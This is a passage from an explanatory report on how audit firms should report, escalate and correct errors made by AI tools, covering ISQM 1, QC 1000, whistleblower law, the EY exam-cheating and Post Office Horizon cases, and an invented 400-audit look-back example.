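A reviewer who finds an error has to tell someone who can act on it, and that person is not always the reviewer's manager. Suppose an auditor notices that an AI summary of a client's loan agreement leaves out a clause that lets the bank demand early repayment. A colleague on another audit mentioned a similar omission last week. The auditor raises the problem with her manager, who asks her to leave the summary as it is because the client publishes its results tomorrow.

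The auditor has found a wrong output, has reason to suspect a fault in the tool, and is under pressure to conceal poor work. Each concern should go to a different person. If she takes them all to her manager, the manager may not pass them on.

### When an output is wrong on one audit

Staff should tell the engagement partner about the missing clause, usually through the manager, because the partner can have the work redone and decides whether to sign the audit report. The clause may also affect the accounts, since a loan the bank can call in early may have to appear as short-term debt.

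If the team is unsure how to treat the loan, it can consult the firm's technical specialists. QC 1000 makes consultation an objective for complex, unusual or unfamiliar matters, and the PCAOB expects the team to carry out the agreed conclusions before the firm issues its report. If the auditor and the partner still disagree, someone with the authority to resolve the difference must do so before the firm issues the report. The FRC's *ISQM (UK) 1*, the UK version of ISQM 1, has similar objectives for consultation and differences of opinion. An auditor can therefore take a disagreement above the partner without accusing anyone of misconduct, which is useful because most disagreements about AI output are probably honest.

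The specialists who decide how to classify the loan may never learn that an AI tool missed the clause.

### When the tool may have a fault

The tool's owner, the person or team that maintains it, needs to hear about suspected faults even if the auditor has already corrected the file. Suppose 200 teams each use the tool on ten loan agreements, and it drops an important clause from 2% of the agreements, making 40 errors. If reviewers catch 40% of the errors, they will find 16, spread across about 15 teams. Nearly every team that finds an error will find only one and may assume it was a chance error. Only someone who receives reports from all the teams can see the pattern.

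The tool's owner at a UK firm may not be able to repair it, because many UK firms use tools from their global network. The FRC standard requires a firm that finds a deficiency in a network resource to tell the network and deal with the effects itself. Firms should also give outside suppliers the information they need. A report about a global tool might pass from the auditor to the UK owner, then to the global team and then to the company that supplies the model. Each handover can lose detail, so the first report needs to be thorough.

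### When someone wants the error hidden

The manager knows the summary is wrong, so his request to leave it in the file is a concern about conduct. The auditor could first take it to the partner. If the partner supports the manager, the auditor needs a way to report the concern without going through either of them, such as the firm's ethics partner or a confidential hotline.

Pressure to stop checking an AI tool's work is often indirect. A partner might say that the tool has passed certification and the budget has no room for rereading contracts. This may be a reasonable judgement about where to spend time, or an instruction to stop checking. One test is whether the partner is willing to record the reason in the audit file.

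A hotline is a poor place to report only a missing clause, because the people who run it can usually investigate conduct but can't test a language model. An auditor who is also concerned about pressure should send the technical details to the tool's owner and report the pressure separately.

An auditor can also go to a regulator, which makes most sense when the firm's leaders are involved or have ignored an earlier report. The PCAOB and the SEC accept tips in the United States, and the FRC accepts them in the UK. A regulator can compel a firm to produce documents, but it is unlikely to act before results that are due the next day.

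### What a usable report contains

A message that the loan tool "missed something again" gives its owner almost nothing to work with. The auditor in the example could instead send this:

| What the owner needs | Example |
|---|---|
| Tool and version | Loan summary tool, version 4.2, used at 10:40 on 3 December |
| Input | Signed agreement of 84 pages, the last 12 of them scanned |
| Prompt and settings | The firm's standard prompt, unchanged |
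| Output | A summary saying that the bank cannot demand repayment before 2029 |
| Expected result | A warning that clause 14 of the second appendix allows earlier repayment if profits fall below £5 million |
| Affected work | The paper on whether the client can pay its debts, and two other loan summaries that nobody has checked yet |

The version shows whether the problem began with an update. The input and prompt let the owner rerun the case. A language model may give a different answer the second time, so the report should also include the original output. The expected result helps the owner tell a fault from a misunderstanding of the tool's purpose. The list of affected work shows whom to warn first.

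The auditor doesn't need to prove what caused the error. She might suspect the scanned pages, but if she reports only that theory, the owner could investigate the wrong cause. It is better to describe what she saw and label the theory as a guess.

A client's loan agreement is confidential, so the report should refer to the document in the audit file instead of attaching a copy. Before a firm sends a case to an outside vendor, it can try to reproduce the error with an invented agreement that has the same layout.

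### Building the report into the tool

Reporting a concern may take an auditor 25 minutes if they have to find the right form, look up the version number and paste in the output. A button beside the output could attach the version, prompt, input reference and output. The auditor would add only the expected result and the affected work, which might take three minutes.

A thumbs-down button would be faster still, but the owner could not tell from it whether the summary was wrong, badly written or just too long. A short list of error types, including omission, would help. The button should also prompt staff to record whether the same output has gone to anyone else, such as the team auditing the client's parent company.

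The reporting system can give each report a number and show the reporter its status. It can also link similar reports, so that the owner can see, for example, that four complaints all concern missing clauses in scanned appendices. If the report is about an AI agent, the system can save the log of steps that led to the error, which the auditor could not reconstruct from memory.

The number of reports is a poor measure of how often a tool fails. If reviewers catch 40% of errors and report a quarter of those they catch, each report stands for ten errors, and the 40 missing clauses would produce only four reports. If the firm then makes reporting easier and the number of reports rises to eight, the tool may be no worse than before. A manager who treats the rise as bad news, or sets a target for reducing it, gives staff a reason to keep quiet.

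Staff should have other ways to report concerns besides the button, because an auditor will not use it to complain about a manager who can read every report from the team.

### Rules on complaints and allegations

ISQM 1 requires every firm it covers to have policies or procedures for receiving, investigating and resolving complaints and allegations. In the UK version, these complaints and allegations are about work that fails to meet professional standards or legal requirements, or about breaches of the firm's own quality policies. The requirement does not mention anonymity or retaliation.

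Under a broader objective in the FRC standard, a firm's culture should reinforce its staff's responsibility to exchange information with the firm and with one another, and engagement teams should pass on relevant and reliable information as they work. This covers a report that an AI tool misses clauses, even if nobody has broken a rule. For audits of financial statements, UK firms must also have arrangements for handling and recording incidents that may seriously affect the integrity of their work. The same fault in fifty audits might count as such an incident, though a single missed clause normally would not.

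QC 1000 is more specific about complaints. From 15 December 2026, a firm's policies must explain how it receives, investigates and addresses complaints from inside and outside the firm, and how it protects the people who make them from retaliation. The firm must make the policies available to all its staff and to others who take part in its audits. It should match the effort it puts into an investigation to the significance of the complaint.

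A firm that issued audit reports for more than 100 issuers (mainly companies that sell securities to the public) in the previous calendar year must also offer a confidential and anonymous way to submit complaints. It must protect the confidentiality of those who complain while it investigates. In their guidance, PCAOB staff suggest a website, a toll-free number or a mobile app. The firm can run this itself or use an outside provider. Smaller firms should consider whether they need something similar.

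According to the SEC's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board; Order Granting Approval of QC 1000* (2024), only 13 of about 1,600 registered firms were above this threshold. But PCAOB (2026) figures for the 18 months to November 2023 imply that firms with more than 100 issuer clients audited about two-thirds of all issuers.

The PCAOB (2025) postponed the whole standard, including these duties, by a year because some firms had met problems they might not be able to solve by the original date. Firms could adopt most of the standard early, so some may already run such a programme.

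The September 2026 amendments did not change the complaints programme, but they removed a requirement for the largest firms to have an outsider evaluate the main judgements behind their annual assessment of quality control, as the PCAOB announced. That outsider might have questioned a firm that received many reports about a tool and still found nothing wrong with its controls, though the role would not necessarily have included handling complaints.

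It is hard to keep a report anonymous and still include enough detail to act on. The tool's version, the client's agreement and the affected working paper identify the audit, and perhaps only two people on that audit used the tool. An outside provider can remove some of these details before passing on a complaint, and can let the firm send the reporter questions through a case number. In a firm of eight people, colleagues will probably guess who made the report anyway, so protection from retaliation matters more than anonymity.

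### Where company staff can turn

An accountant who finds that an AI tool codes repair bills as equipment should normally tell the financial controller and the tool's owner. If the controller does nothing, or wants to keep the error because it inflates profit, the accountant can go to the audit committee, a group of directors who oversee the company's financial reporting and its relationship with the auditor.

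The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the audit committee of a US-listed company to have procedures to handle complaints about accounting, internal accounting controls and auditing. These procedures must also let employees submit concerns about questionable accounting or auditing confidentially and anonymously. PCAOB staff compare the process that QC 1000 requires of larger audit firms to this duty. The UK Corporate Governance Code calls for boards to give staff a confidential way to raise concerns, anonymously if they wish, or to explain why they have not.

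The American duty works well for reports about unreliable tools, because a complaint about internal accounting controls need not accuse anyone of fraud. But an audit committee can't read a report on every miscoded invoice, so the company could have the tool's owner handle single errors and send the committee any repeated fault, any error that may be material, and any complaint that a manager discouraged reporting.

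### What the law protects

The law does not always protect staff who use a reporting channel. In the United States, Sarbanes-Oxley protects employees who report what they reasonably believe to be certain kinds of fraud or a violation of SEC rules, including when they report it to a supervisor. In 2014, the Supreme Court extended this protection to employees of a listed company's private contractors, which can include its audit firm. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 adds financial awards and stronger remedies, but the Court held in 2018 that the Act's protection against retaliation covers only people who have reported to the SEC.

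UK law protects workers who disclose information if they reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show a listed kind of wrongdoing, such as a crime, a breach of a legal obligation or the concealment of either. They can report it to their employer or, under stricter conditions, to a body such as the FRC. A 2014 Supreme Court ruling extended the protection to members of limited liability partnerships, the legal form of most large UK audit firms, so it can cover partners as well as junior staff.

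The EU's whistleblower directive of 2019 covers breaches of EU law in listed fields, including financial services and statutory audit. Employers with at least 50 workers generally need an internal reporting channel. They must acknowledge a report within seven days and tell the reporter what they are doing about it within three months. Three months is far too long for an auditor with a filing deadline, but the complaints provisions of ISQM 1 and QC 1000 contain no comparable duty to report back.

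All of these laws were written with wrongdoing in mind. But a tool can be unreliable, making more errors than it should, even when nobody has broken a rule or hidden anything. The table shows how the provisions seem to apply to a report about such a tool.

| Provision | Does it cover a report that a tool is merely unreliable? |
|---|---|
| ISQM 1, exchange of information | Yes |
| ISQM 1, complaints and allegations | Only if audit work fell below standards or someone broke the firm's policies |
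| QC 1000, complaints programme | Probably, if the errors suggest that the firm's controls over technology are inadequate |
| Sarbanes-Oxley, audit committee procedures | Yes, if the tool affects the company's accounting or internal controls |
| Whistleblower laws in the US, UK and EU | Usually not, unless the reporter reasonably believes that there is also a breach of the relevant law |

QC 1000 is the least certain case. Its complaints programme deals with potential noncompliance, but the standard also requires firms to have policies that make their technology reliable enough for their audits. An auditor who reports that a tool keeps missing repayment clauses is arguably reporting that those policies don't work. But if the tool's error rate is within the limit the firm set at certification, the firm could reply that it has complied. PCAOB staff allow firms to cover AI tools as a group in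 these policies, so a complaint about one tool could also raise doubts about the policies for the others.

If a finance director learns that a tool has overstated profit by £1.37 million and publishes the accounts anyway, an employee who reports this has a much stronger legal claim to protection than one who reported the coding errors a month earlier. But a firm should want the earlier report, when the problem is cheapest to fix. It can protect people who report early by promising in its own policy that nobody will suffer for reporting a suspected fault in good faith, even if there turns out to be no fault.

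### Why people keep quiet

Many people say nothing even when they know whom to tell. In a study published in 2003, Frances Milliken and colleagues interviewed 40 employees in consulting, finance and other industries, and 85% recalled at least one occasion when they had felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. Their most common reason was fear of being seen negatively, and a quarter thought that speaking up would achieve nothing. The sample was small and did not focus on auditors, but research on auditors points to similar obstacles.

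One reason staff may not report concerns about an AI tool is the fear of a poor appraisal. In experiments published in 2016, Joseph Brazel and colleagues asked experienced auditors to evaluate a subordinate who had investigated a discrepancy. The evaluators gave lower ratings when the investigation had not uncovered a misstatement, even though the decision to investigate had been appropriate. An auditor who doubts an AI tool faces the same risk. If one suspicion in ten is justified, an auditor who raises them all will appear to have wasted time on the other nine.

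QC 1000 helps somewhat here, because it calls for annual evaluations and for pay plans in which quality plays a critical part. A firm could credit an auditor for a well-documented report of a concern, whatever the outcome. If it rewarded only reports that led to a confirmed fault, it would repeat the bias that Brazel and colleagues found.

Time budgets also discourage reporting. In a survey for an American commission on auditors' responsibilities, published in 1978, more than half of the accountants who responded admitted signing off audit steps they had not completed, and time pressure was a leading reason. The survey is old and concerns a different lapse, but someone who skips a required step to meet a budget is unlikely to spend 25 minutes on a voluntary report. Reporting takes time from the auditor's own team but mostly benefits other teams. Firms could let staff charge the time to a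 central code instead of the client's budget.

Whether staff raise concerns also depends on how the person in charge reacts. In a 2016 study combining survey evidence with experiments, Mark Nelson, Chad Proell and Amy Randel found that auditors were more willing to raise issues with a leader who emphasized the team's success than with one who emphasized personal success. Anna Gold and colleagues reported in 2014 that auditors were more willing to report errors in an office that treated mistakes as a chance to learn than in one that looked for someone to blame. Both studies relied largely on what auditors said they would do in a described situation, and auditors may be less willing to speak up to a partner in person.

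Staff's willingness to report a concern can also depend on how earlier reports were handled. Eileen Taylor and Mary Curtis found in a 2013 study that auditors' willingness to report a colleague depended on how the firm had responded to earlier reports and on whether the colleague was a peer or a superior. For a 2006 study of incident reporting in hospitals, Sue Evans and colleagues surveyed 186 doctors and 587 nurses in South Australia. Both groups most often named a lack of feedback as a barrier to reporting (58% of doctors and 62% of nurses). They were least likely to report near misses and harm that developed slowly. An auditor who notices a missing clause in time has also had a near miss, and may see no reason to report an error that did no damage.

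These studies suggest that an automatic thank-you message will not be enough. The auditor needs to hear what the owner found, even if the owner decides that the tool worked as intended.

### EY's undisclosed tip

In June 2019, SEC investigators asked EY's US firm about complaints of cheating on internal tests and training exams. An EY employee had just reported that a colleague had shared the answers to an ethics exam. But the firm's reply gave the impression that it had no current problem with cheating.

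EY investigated the tip and confirmed that staff had cheated. Its senior lawyers discussed the matter with senior managers, but the firm did not correct what it had told the SEC. In a settlement in June 2022, EY admitted the facts and agreed to pay $100 million, then the largest penalty the SEC had imposed on an audit firm. The SEC found that 49 EY audit professionals had sent or received answers to ethics exams, and that hundreds more had cheated on other courses. Many others knew and didn't report it.

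The internal channel got the employee's tip to people who could investigate it, but the firm then failed to pass on bad news about itself. The same could happen with an AI tool if an inspector asks about known faults and the person who answers has not seen the reports, or has seen them and hopes to fix the problem first. A firm can reduce this risk by making someone responsible for checking reports from both the tool's owner and the hotline before it answers, and for correcting the answer if new information arrives. QC 1000's complaints provisions do not require a firm to send each complaint to the PCAOB, so the regulator may depend on a truthful reply when it asks.

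### The Horizon reports

Users of the Horizon system reported faults to the Post Office for years, but it trusted the software over them. Fujitsu supplied Horizon, which kept the accounts of post office branches across the UK from about 2000. When the system showed a shortfall, the Post Office expected the sub-postmaster who ran the branch to make up the difference. Many called a helpline, and some later testified that its staff had told them nobody else had the problem. The Post Office itself prosecuted about 700 people between 1999 and 2015, in cases that relied on Horizon data.

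In 2019, the High Court in London found that bugs in Horizon had caused shortfalls in branch accounts. One bug, discovered in 2010, had affected about 60 branches. According to notes from a meeting, Post Office and Fujitsu staff were concerned that branches would blame Horizon for other discrepancies if they learned of the bug, and that it might affect court cases.

Horizon was conventional accounting software, and an auditor is in a much stronger position than a sub-postmaster was. The auditor can open the loan agreement and point to the missing clause, whereas sub-postmasters often couldn't see the data that would have explained a shortfall, and they had to pay the shortfall themselves. But an audit firm that has spent millions on a tool and advertised it to clients also has reasons to blame the user, and so does an owner who certified the tool. Someone without a stake in the tool should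 therefore be able to review the owner's decision to dismiss a report.

The helpline also ignored the best evidence that the users were right, which was that other teams had reported the same problem. Suppose that only one in ten single reports comes from a real fault and the rest come from user mistakes, and that a second team has a 60% chance of reporting the same problem if the fault is real and a 5% chance if it isn't. After a second report, the probability of a real fault is (0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.05), or about 57%. After a third, with the same assumptions, it is about 94%. A help desk that considers each report alone will keep putting the probability at 10% however many it receives, and will keep telling people that they have probably made a mistake. If the auditor with the missing clause can see that two other teams have reported the same thing, she will be much harder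 to convince that the mistake was hers.

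## From a reported concern to a correction

Once three audit teams have reported that a tool misses the same clause, the firm has good reason to think the tool is at fault. The firm then has to protect the audits still in progress, find the finished audits that the fault affected, and repair the tool. Different departments usually handle these tasks, and a report can stall each time it passes from one to another.

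### Who decides what

ISQM 1 and QC 1000 both require a firm to assign responsibility for monitoring its quality controls and fixing their deficiencies. Neither specifies who may switch off an AI tool, so each firm must decide. The table shows one workable division of authority.

| Step | Who should decide | How a report can stall |
|---|---|---|
| Log the report and link it to similar ones | The tool's owner | The owner treats each report as a user's mistake |
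| Judge how serious the fault is | The owner and a specialist in audit method | They consider only the audit on which someone noticed it |
| Suspend or restrict the tool | A senior partner who did not buy or certify it | The partner waits for proof of the cause |
| Find other affected audits | The partner in charge of monitoring | Nobody kept a list of the audits that used the tool |
| Correct an affected audit | Its engagement partner | The partner is reluctant to reopen a signed audit |
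| Find the cause and repair the tool | The owner, with the network or vendor | The vendor has other priorities |
| Recertify the tool | The certifying team | The team repeats the tests that missed the fault |
| Check the remedy and answer the reporter | The partner in charge of monitoring | The owner closes the case after the repair |

A firm's formal duties can begin before the tool's owner hears of a problem. In 2024 guidance on QC 1000, PCAOB staff explain that a firm counts as aware of a possible deficiency on an audit as soon as any partner or other principal learns of it. If an engagement partner hears about a missing clause in October and the tool's owner hears in December, the firm counts as aware from October. If a report reaches only a help desk with no partners or other principals, the firm may not count as aware, so a slow help desk can delay the firm's duties as well as the repair.

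An engagement partner can also end the matter too early by correcting only their own audit. If the team finds the missing clause and does the necessary work before the partner signs, there is no engagement deficiency, but PCAOB staff still expect the firm to consider whether the problem reveals a weakness in its quality control. In one of their examples, a team member tells the people who support a template for auditing share-based pay that it contains a faulty formula.

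### What the standards require

Under ISQM 1, a firm evaluates its monitoring findings to decide whether its system of quality management has a deficiency. If so, it investigates the root causes, judges how severe and widespread the deficiency is, and designs a remedy that addresses the causes. The person in charge of monitoring must then evaluate whether the remedy works. If an audit team left out required work, or its report may be wrong, the firm must also act on that audit.

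QC 1000 follows a similar sequence. The firm must respond to every engagement deficiency and consider whether it also indicates a quality control deficiency, meaning a weakness in the firm-wide system that leaves too high a risk of substandard work. The firm must analyze the root causes of quality control deficiencies. The standard sets no deadlines. In their 2026 answers to firms' questions, PCAOB staff say that how quickly a firm should act depends on how severe and widespread the matter is, the risk to audit quality, and whether it needs immediate action. A firm can set its own deadlines, such as one working day to decide whether to restrict a tool.

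One of the September 2026 amendments lets a firm consider other safeguards against the same risk when deciding whether a tool's fault is a quality control deficiency. This makes it easier to argue that a fault is not a deficiency because auditors review the tool's output. But the safeguards have to be effective, and a firm whose reviewers catch only 40% of omissions can hardly claim that their review makes up for a tool that keeps omitting things. Under the 2024 staff guidance, a firm also can't count measures introduced after the problem comes to light.

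A separate standard, AS 2901, covers engagement deficiencies that a firm finds after issuing its audit report. The PCAOB amended and renamed it along with QC 1000, and the new version takes effect on the same day as QC 1000. The firm must act unless it is probable that nobody still relies on the report. PCAOB staff say the firm should almost always assume that people rely on a report in the company's latest SEC filing, even if next year's report is due soon.

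The firm may remedy the deficiency by performing the procedure the team left out, or an alternative that provides the missing evidence. If the firm learns of facts that might have changed its report, another standard (AS 2905) applies, and the company may have to correct its accounts. Even when nobody relies on the report, the firm has to include the deficiency when it evaluates its quality control.

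### An invented case: one fault, 400 audits

In this invented case, a US firm has used a tool on 400 audits in a year, 330 of them finished and 70 in progress. The tool reads sales contracts and lists the terms that affect revenue, but it misses price-protection clauses, which promise distributors a credit if the seller cuts its prices while the distributors still hold the goods. A company that expects to pay such credits has to deduct them from revenue, so an auditor who doesn't know about the clause may accept a revenue figure that is too high.

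The first team reports a missing clause on 6 October. The owner logs it as user error and does the same with a second report in November. A third report arrives on 1 December, and a new member of the help desk notices that all three concern the same clause.

The firm doesn't yet know the cause, but it has to decide what to do about the 70 audits in progress. If it suspends the tool, teams will have to read the contracts themselves, which would take 30 hours an audit, or 2,100 hours in total. The firm could instead let teams keep using the tool if they also search each contract for wording typical of price protection and ask the company's sales director about such promises. These checks would take two hours an audit, or 140 hours in total.

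The restriction is the better choice if the fault is limited to one clause. The firm can get some evidence of whether it is within a day by running the tool on contracts with other unusual terms that its specialists have already identified. If the tool also misses those terms, the firm should suspend it. PCAOB staff accept temporary remedies while a firm works on a permanent one.

The firm restricts the tool on 2 December and explains why to every team that has used it. It also phones the teams due to sign that week. The message may prompt new reports from teams that had already found the same gap and quietly corrected their own files.

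### Estimating how many audits are affected

If only one omission in ten leads to a report, as in the loan-tool example, the best estimate from three reports is 30 affected audits. At that rate, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to about 84, because the number of omissions that get reported varies by chance. If the reporting rate is 5% instead, the best estimate doubles to 60.

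The firm therefore needs to look at the contracts again. According to its records, 120 of the 400 companies sell through distributors, and all three reports came from audits of these companies. Auditors reread the contracts from 40 of the 120 audits, chosen at random, and find that the tool missed a price-protection clause in 10 of those audits. This 25% rate suggests that about 30 of the 120 audits are affected (95% confidence interval: 18 to 46).

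The firm also tests its assumption that the other 280 audits are safe. Auditors reread the contracts for a random 60 of them and find no missed clauses. This result is still compatible with up to about 12 affected audits among the 280.

A sample shows roughly how many audits have the problem, but not which ones. The firm expects about 20 more among the 80 distributor audits it hasn't reread, so it has to check all 80, which takes 240 hours at three hours each. For the remaining 220 audits of other companies, it runs a text search for the clause's usual wording and asks the engagement teams about any matches. It finds 20 more affected audits in the distributor group and one in the other, bringing the total to 31.

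The look-back would be smaller if the fault had begun with an update to the model. The firm could then exclude audits that used the earlier version, provided it had recorded which version each team used.

### Deciding which audits to reopen

The size of the possible error depends on how much unsold stock the distributors hold and how far prices are likely to fall. At one company, distributors held $40 million of its goods at year end, and the company usually cuts prices by 4%. It should have deducted about $1.6 million from revenue, which is above its auditor's threshold of $1 million for a material misstatement. At another company, distributors held $6 million of goods, and the same calculation gives $240,000. Its auditor would add this error to any others the company has left uncorrected, because together they might be material.

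The firm sorts the 31 audits as follows.

| Situation | Audits | What the firm does |
|---|---|---|
| The partner has not yet signed the report | 6 | Completes the work on the clause before signing |
| The report is out, but other tests in the file cover the credits | 14 | Records why the evidence is still sufficient |
| The report is out, and the file lacks evidence on the credits | 9 | Reopens the work and finds no material misstatement |
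| The report is out, and revenue may be materially wrong | 2 | Reopens the work and raises the matter with the company |

On the 14 audits in the second row, the team had tested credits the company paid to distributors after year end, so it already had evidence about their size. An engagement partner has an interest in deciding that an audit belongs in this row, so someone outside the team should review the decision.

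Three reports led the firm to identify 31 affected audits, 11 of which it reopened after issuing its audit report. If it had responded only to the three teams, it would have left up to 28 audits uncorrected, possibly including both audits with a material error.

### A narrower duty to look for similar deficiencies

The PCAOB's original version of QC 1000 required a firm that found any engagement deficiency to evaluate whether similar ones existed on other audits. On 9 September 2026, the PCAOB narrowed this duty. A firm will have to check other audits only if the deficiency "resulted or could result in" insufficient evidence for the conclusion on an audit, or in an inappropriate overall conclusion. Bramwell reported that the SEC approved the amendments on 2 November, so the narrower duty will apply from the day QC 1000 takes effect.

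The PCAOB proposed the change in June in its *Supplemental Request for Comment* (2026), citing objections from EY and KPMG. The two firms had said that the original duty could be complex, highly subjective and costly, and that it partly duplicated the monitoring that firms already do. EY also warned of unintended consequences but gave no specific examples. The PCAOB thought a narrower duty would cut costs and focus firms on the deficiencies that most threaten audit quality. The Center for Audit Quality (2026), which represents audit firms, supported the change.

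The words "could result" extend the duty beyond cases where the deficiency left an opinion unsupported, the only cases some firms had wanted it to cover. In the PCAOB's example, a team fails to ask banks to confirm a company's cash balances, but the company holds so little cash that the omission does no harm. The firm must still ask whether the same failure could matter on another audit where cash is significant.

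By the same reasoning, the firm in the invented case would have had to look at other audits even if the first report had come from a company with hardly any distributors, because a missed price-protection clause could leave the auditors without enough evidence for a larger company's revenue.

Other faults in AI tools would fall outside the duty. The PCAOB's examples of excluded deficiencies are failing to make a required communication to an audit committee and being late to file a form that discloses who took part in an audit. If an AI tool that drafts letters to audit committees leaves out a required item, the firm has to deal with the letter it knows about, but this provision no longer requires it to check the others. The firm must still decide whether the omission reveals a quality control deficiency, which depends partly on how widespread the problem is. A careful firm will therefore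 often check some of the other letters anyway.

The change attracted little public opposition. Ho reports in *PCAOB scales back quality control standard following audit firm criticism* that the board voted unanimously. The objections she describes, from investor representatives and board member George Botic, were to removing the external reviewer for the largest firms. Investor groups had also warned in 2025 against using the standard's one-year delay to justify broader revisions.

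There is still a case against the change when audits use AI tools. A shared tool that makes an error in one audit has probably made the same error in others, whereas an auditor's forgotten procedure may affect only one. Software can often search for the repeated error with little effort. The firm also has to judge whether a deficiency could matter before it has looked at the other audits, when it knows least. The narrower duty seems reasonable for individual lapses, but a firm would do better to keep the broader rule as its own policy for shared tools.

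### Finding the cause and repairing the tool

PCAOB staff suggest that firms doing a root cause analysis ask what happened, why it happened, whether it has happened before, and whether it resembles other deficiencies. A firm can interview the teams and examine data such as hours worked and training records. Staff also recommend studying work that went well.

In the invented case, following this last suggestion reveals the problem. The tool found price-protection clauses on some audits, always under a heading such as "Credits and refunds". The clauses it missed were under "Marketing support". The prompt includes an instruction to ignore marketing terms, because early users complained about irrelevant results.

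As well as rewriting the prompt, the firm should ask why its tests missed the fault before release. The certifying team had taken its test contracts from the pilot audits, which were all of companies that sell directly to their customers. The FRC found in its 2025 review of certification that some UK firms pilot tools on lower-risk audits. This limits the harm a faulty tool can do, but it can also hide faults that appear only in more complicated contracts. Unless the team changes how it chooses test contracts, it could miss a similar fault in its next tool.

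A firm can also end its analysis too early by blaming the reviewers. If it concludes that they should have read the contracts more carefully, it will probably respond by emailing a reminder. Reviewers in experiments miss so many errors that using different people on these audits would probably not have changed the result much.

In the look-back, the firm found 140 contracts in which the tool missed the clause. It uses 70 of them to refine the prompt and keeps the other 70 for the final test. If the repaired tool finds the clause in all 70, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate for such clauses is 4.2%, or higher if many of the contracts share a template. The certifying team also repeats the original tests, because a prompt that puts more emphasis on marketing terms could make the model miss something else. The team then recertifies the tool, and the firm lifts the restriction and tells users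 what has changed.

### When a network or vendor owns the tool

A firm that can't repair a network's or vendor's tool can still restrict it or stop using it, and should not have to wait for the owner's diagnosis to do so. Suppose the firm signs 20 audits a week that use the tool, and a fault affects 31 in every 400 of them. If the vendor takes six weeks to repair the fault and the firm does nothing in the meantime, the firm will sign about nine more affected audits.

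Under QC 1000, the firm stays responsible for how a network's or vendor's fault affects the firm's own quality control. It can work with the vendor on a remedy or end the relationship, and it must judge for itself whether a network's remedy is good enough. The firm must also ask the network for the results of any monitoring done on the firm's behalf. If the network doesn't supply them, the firm can't take that monitoring into account when planning its own.

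This works only if everyone knows who monitors what. In 2025, the FRC advised the six largest UK firms to define who is responsible for monitoring global tools. Otherwise, the UK firm may assume the global team is watching for faults, while the global team assumes national firms will report them.

A vendor may be able to see a pattern across ten audit firms that have each received only one report, but it has a commercial reason to say little. A firm can reduce this problem with a contract that requires the vendor to tell it about confirmed faults reported by other customers and to keep old versions of the model available for testing.

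### Checking that the remedy worked

Under QC 1000, a quality control deficiency counts as remediated only once the firm has fully carried out the remedy, tested it and found it effective. Repairing the tool or making substantial progress on the remedy is not enough. If the remedy doesn't work, the firm can adjust it, add to it or look again for other causes.

PCAOB staff say that people generally can't monitor their own work, so someone other than the tool's owner should run this check. It should also involve more than waiting for new complaints. If ten more audits were affected and each had a 10% chance of producing a report, there would be a 35% chance of receiving no reports.

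In the invented case, auditors reread the contracts on 30 new audits of companies that sell through distributors and find that the repaired tool missed nothing. If the tool were still missing clauses on a quarter of these audits, as it did before the repair, the chance of finding no misses in all 30 would be less than one in 5,000. The repair has clearly helped, although the result is compatible with missed clauses on up to 9.5% of such audits.

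The firm should also ask the three teams that reported the fault to run the repaired tool on their own contracts, which takes a few minutes. The first two teams deserve to hear that they were right, because the firm had logged their reports as mistakes.

### What the largest UK firms were measuring

Firms need a way to tell whether a tool improves or harms their audits. When the FRC questioned the six largest UK firms in 2024, none formally measured the effect of its automated tools on audit quality. They mostly monitored only their more widely used tools, and mainly counted how many teams used them, typically for licensing. One firm reported usage against targets. The FRC understood that the firms were looking to develop their monitoring further, and that they sometimes considered the use of tools in their root cause analyses.

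Emily Jefferis, KPMG's UK head of audit quality, replied that assessing AI's effect on quality is "a subjective matter", according to Accountancy Age's *Big accountancy firms fail to monitor AI’s impact on audit quality*. She said KPMG carefully monitors the adoption of all its tools with a range of indicators and was close to its aim of giving every auditor AI to use on every audit.

She has a point about the difficulty. Most accounts contain no material misstatement, so a poor audit and a good one usually end with the same opinion. Firms also choose which audits get a new tool first. If they start with low-risk companies, audits that use the tool will show fewer problems than other audits even if the tool doesn't help.

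But a firm can count many things that bear on quality, such as how many clauses a tool misses and how many of those its reviewers catch. Adoption figures don't measure either. The tool in the invented case could have met every usage target while missing price-protection clauses on 31 audits.

Little is publicly known about what the firms have done since. Parallel audits such as KPMG's Project Exponential could allow a direct comparison of quality, but KPMG has not published the number of errors on either side. The FRC's planned review of how firms govern and monitor generative AI should show whether they now measure more than how often it is used.

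### Four measures and how they can mislead

The evidence on reviewers, and on why staff keep quiet, points to four measures that a firm could start collecting now.

| Measure | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate, the share of outputs that reviewers change or reject | A change in the tool or in how people review it | It falls when the tool improves, and also when reviewers stop checking |
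| Share of planted errors that reviewers catch | How well review works as a safeguard | The planted errors may be easier to find than real ones, or staff may recognise the exercise |
| Time to correction | How long audits remain exposed to a known fault | The firm can start the clock late, stop it early or leave out unsolved cases |
| Share of reports answered | Whether staff have a reason to keep reporting | An automatic acknowledgement may count as an answer |

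The override rate is most useful alongside an independent check. Suppose it falls from 6% to 2% over a year. The firm could have specialists check 200 outputs that reviewers accepted against the source documents. If 2 are wrong, the tool has probably improved, but if 12 are wrong, the reviewers have probably become less careful. A firm should not set a target for this rate, because reviewers could meet it by making trivial changes.

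The firm should report the results for planted omissions separately from those for other planted errors. A team that catches nine of ten wrong dates but one of ten missing clauses has an overall catch rate of 50%. That figure doesn't show that the team misses most omissions, which is the weakness that matters most in a contract tool.

The measured time to correction depends heavily on the starting point. In the invented case, the firm restricted its tool one day after the third report but 57 days after the first. The 57-day figure is more informative because it includes the weeks when the owner dismissed the problem. The firm should also record when it corrected the last affected audit, which may be months after it repaired the tool.

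Leaving open reports out of the average can make a slow process look fast. If a firm closes eight reports in five days each and has two still open after 90 days, the average for closed reports is five days. Counting the 90 days each open report has already taken raises the average to 22 days, and the final average will be higher because those two reports are not yet closed.

Even if the firm doesn't count automatic acknowledgements, the owner can bring the share of reports answered to 100% by telling every reporter that the tool works as intended. In the invented case, the October and November reports would both have counted as answered if the owner had told the teams that the mistake was theirs. The firm could ask reporters whether they agree with the outcome, and have someone independent re-examine a sample of the cases the owner dismissed.

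## Records of oversight and outside inspection

A firm can measure how many errors its reviewers catch during an audit, but an inspector usually arrives months after the audit ends. The inspector therefore has to judge the review from the records the firm kept of it, which may be only a name and a date.

### What a signature leaves out

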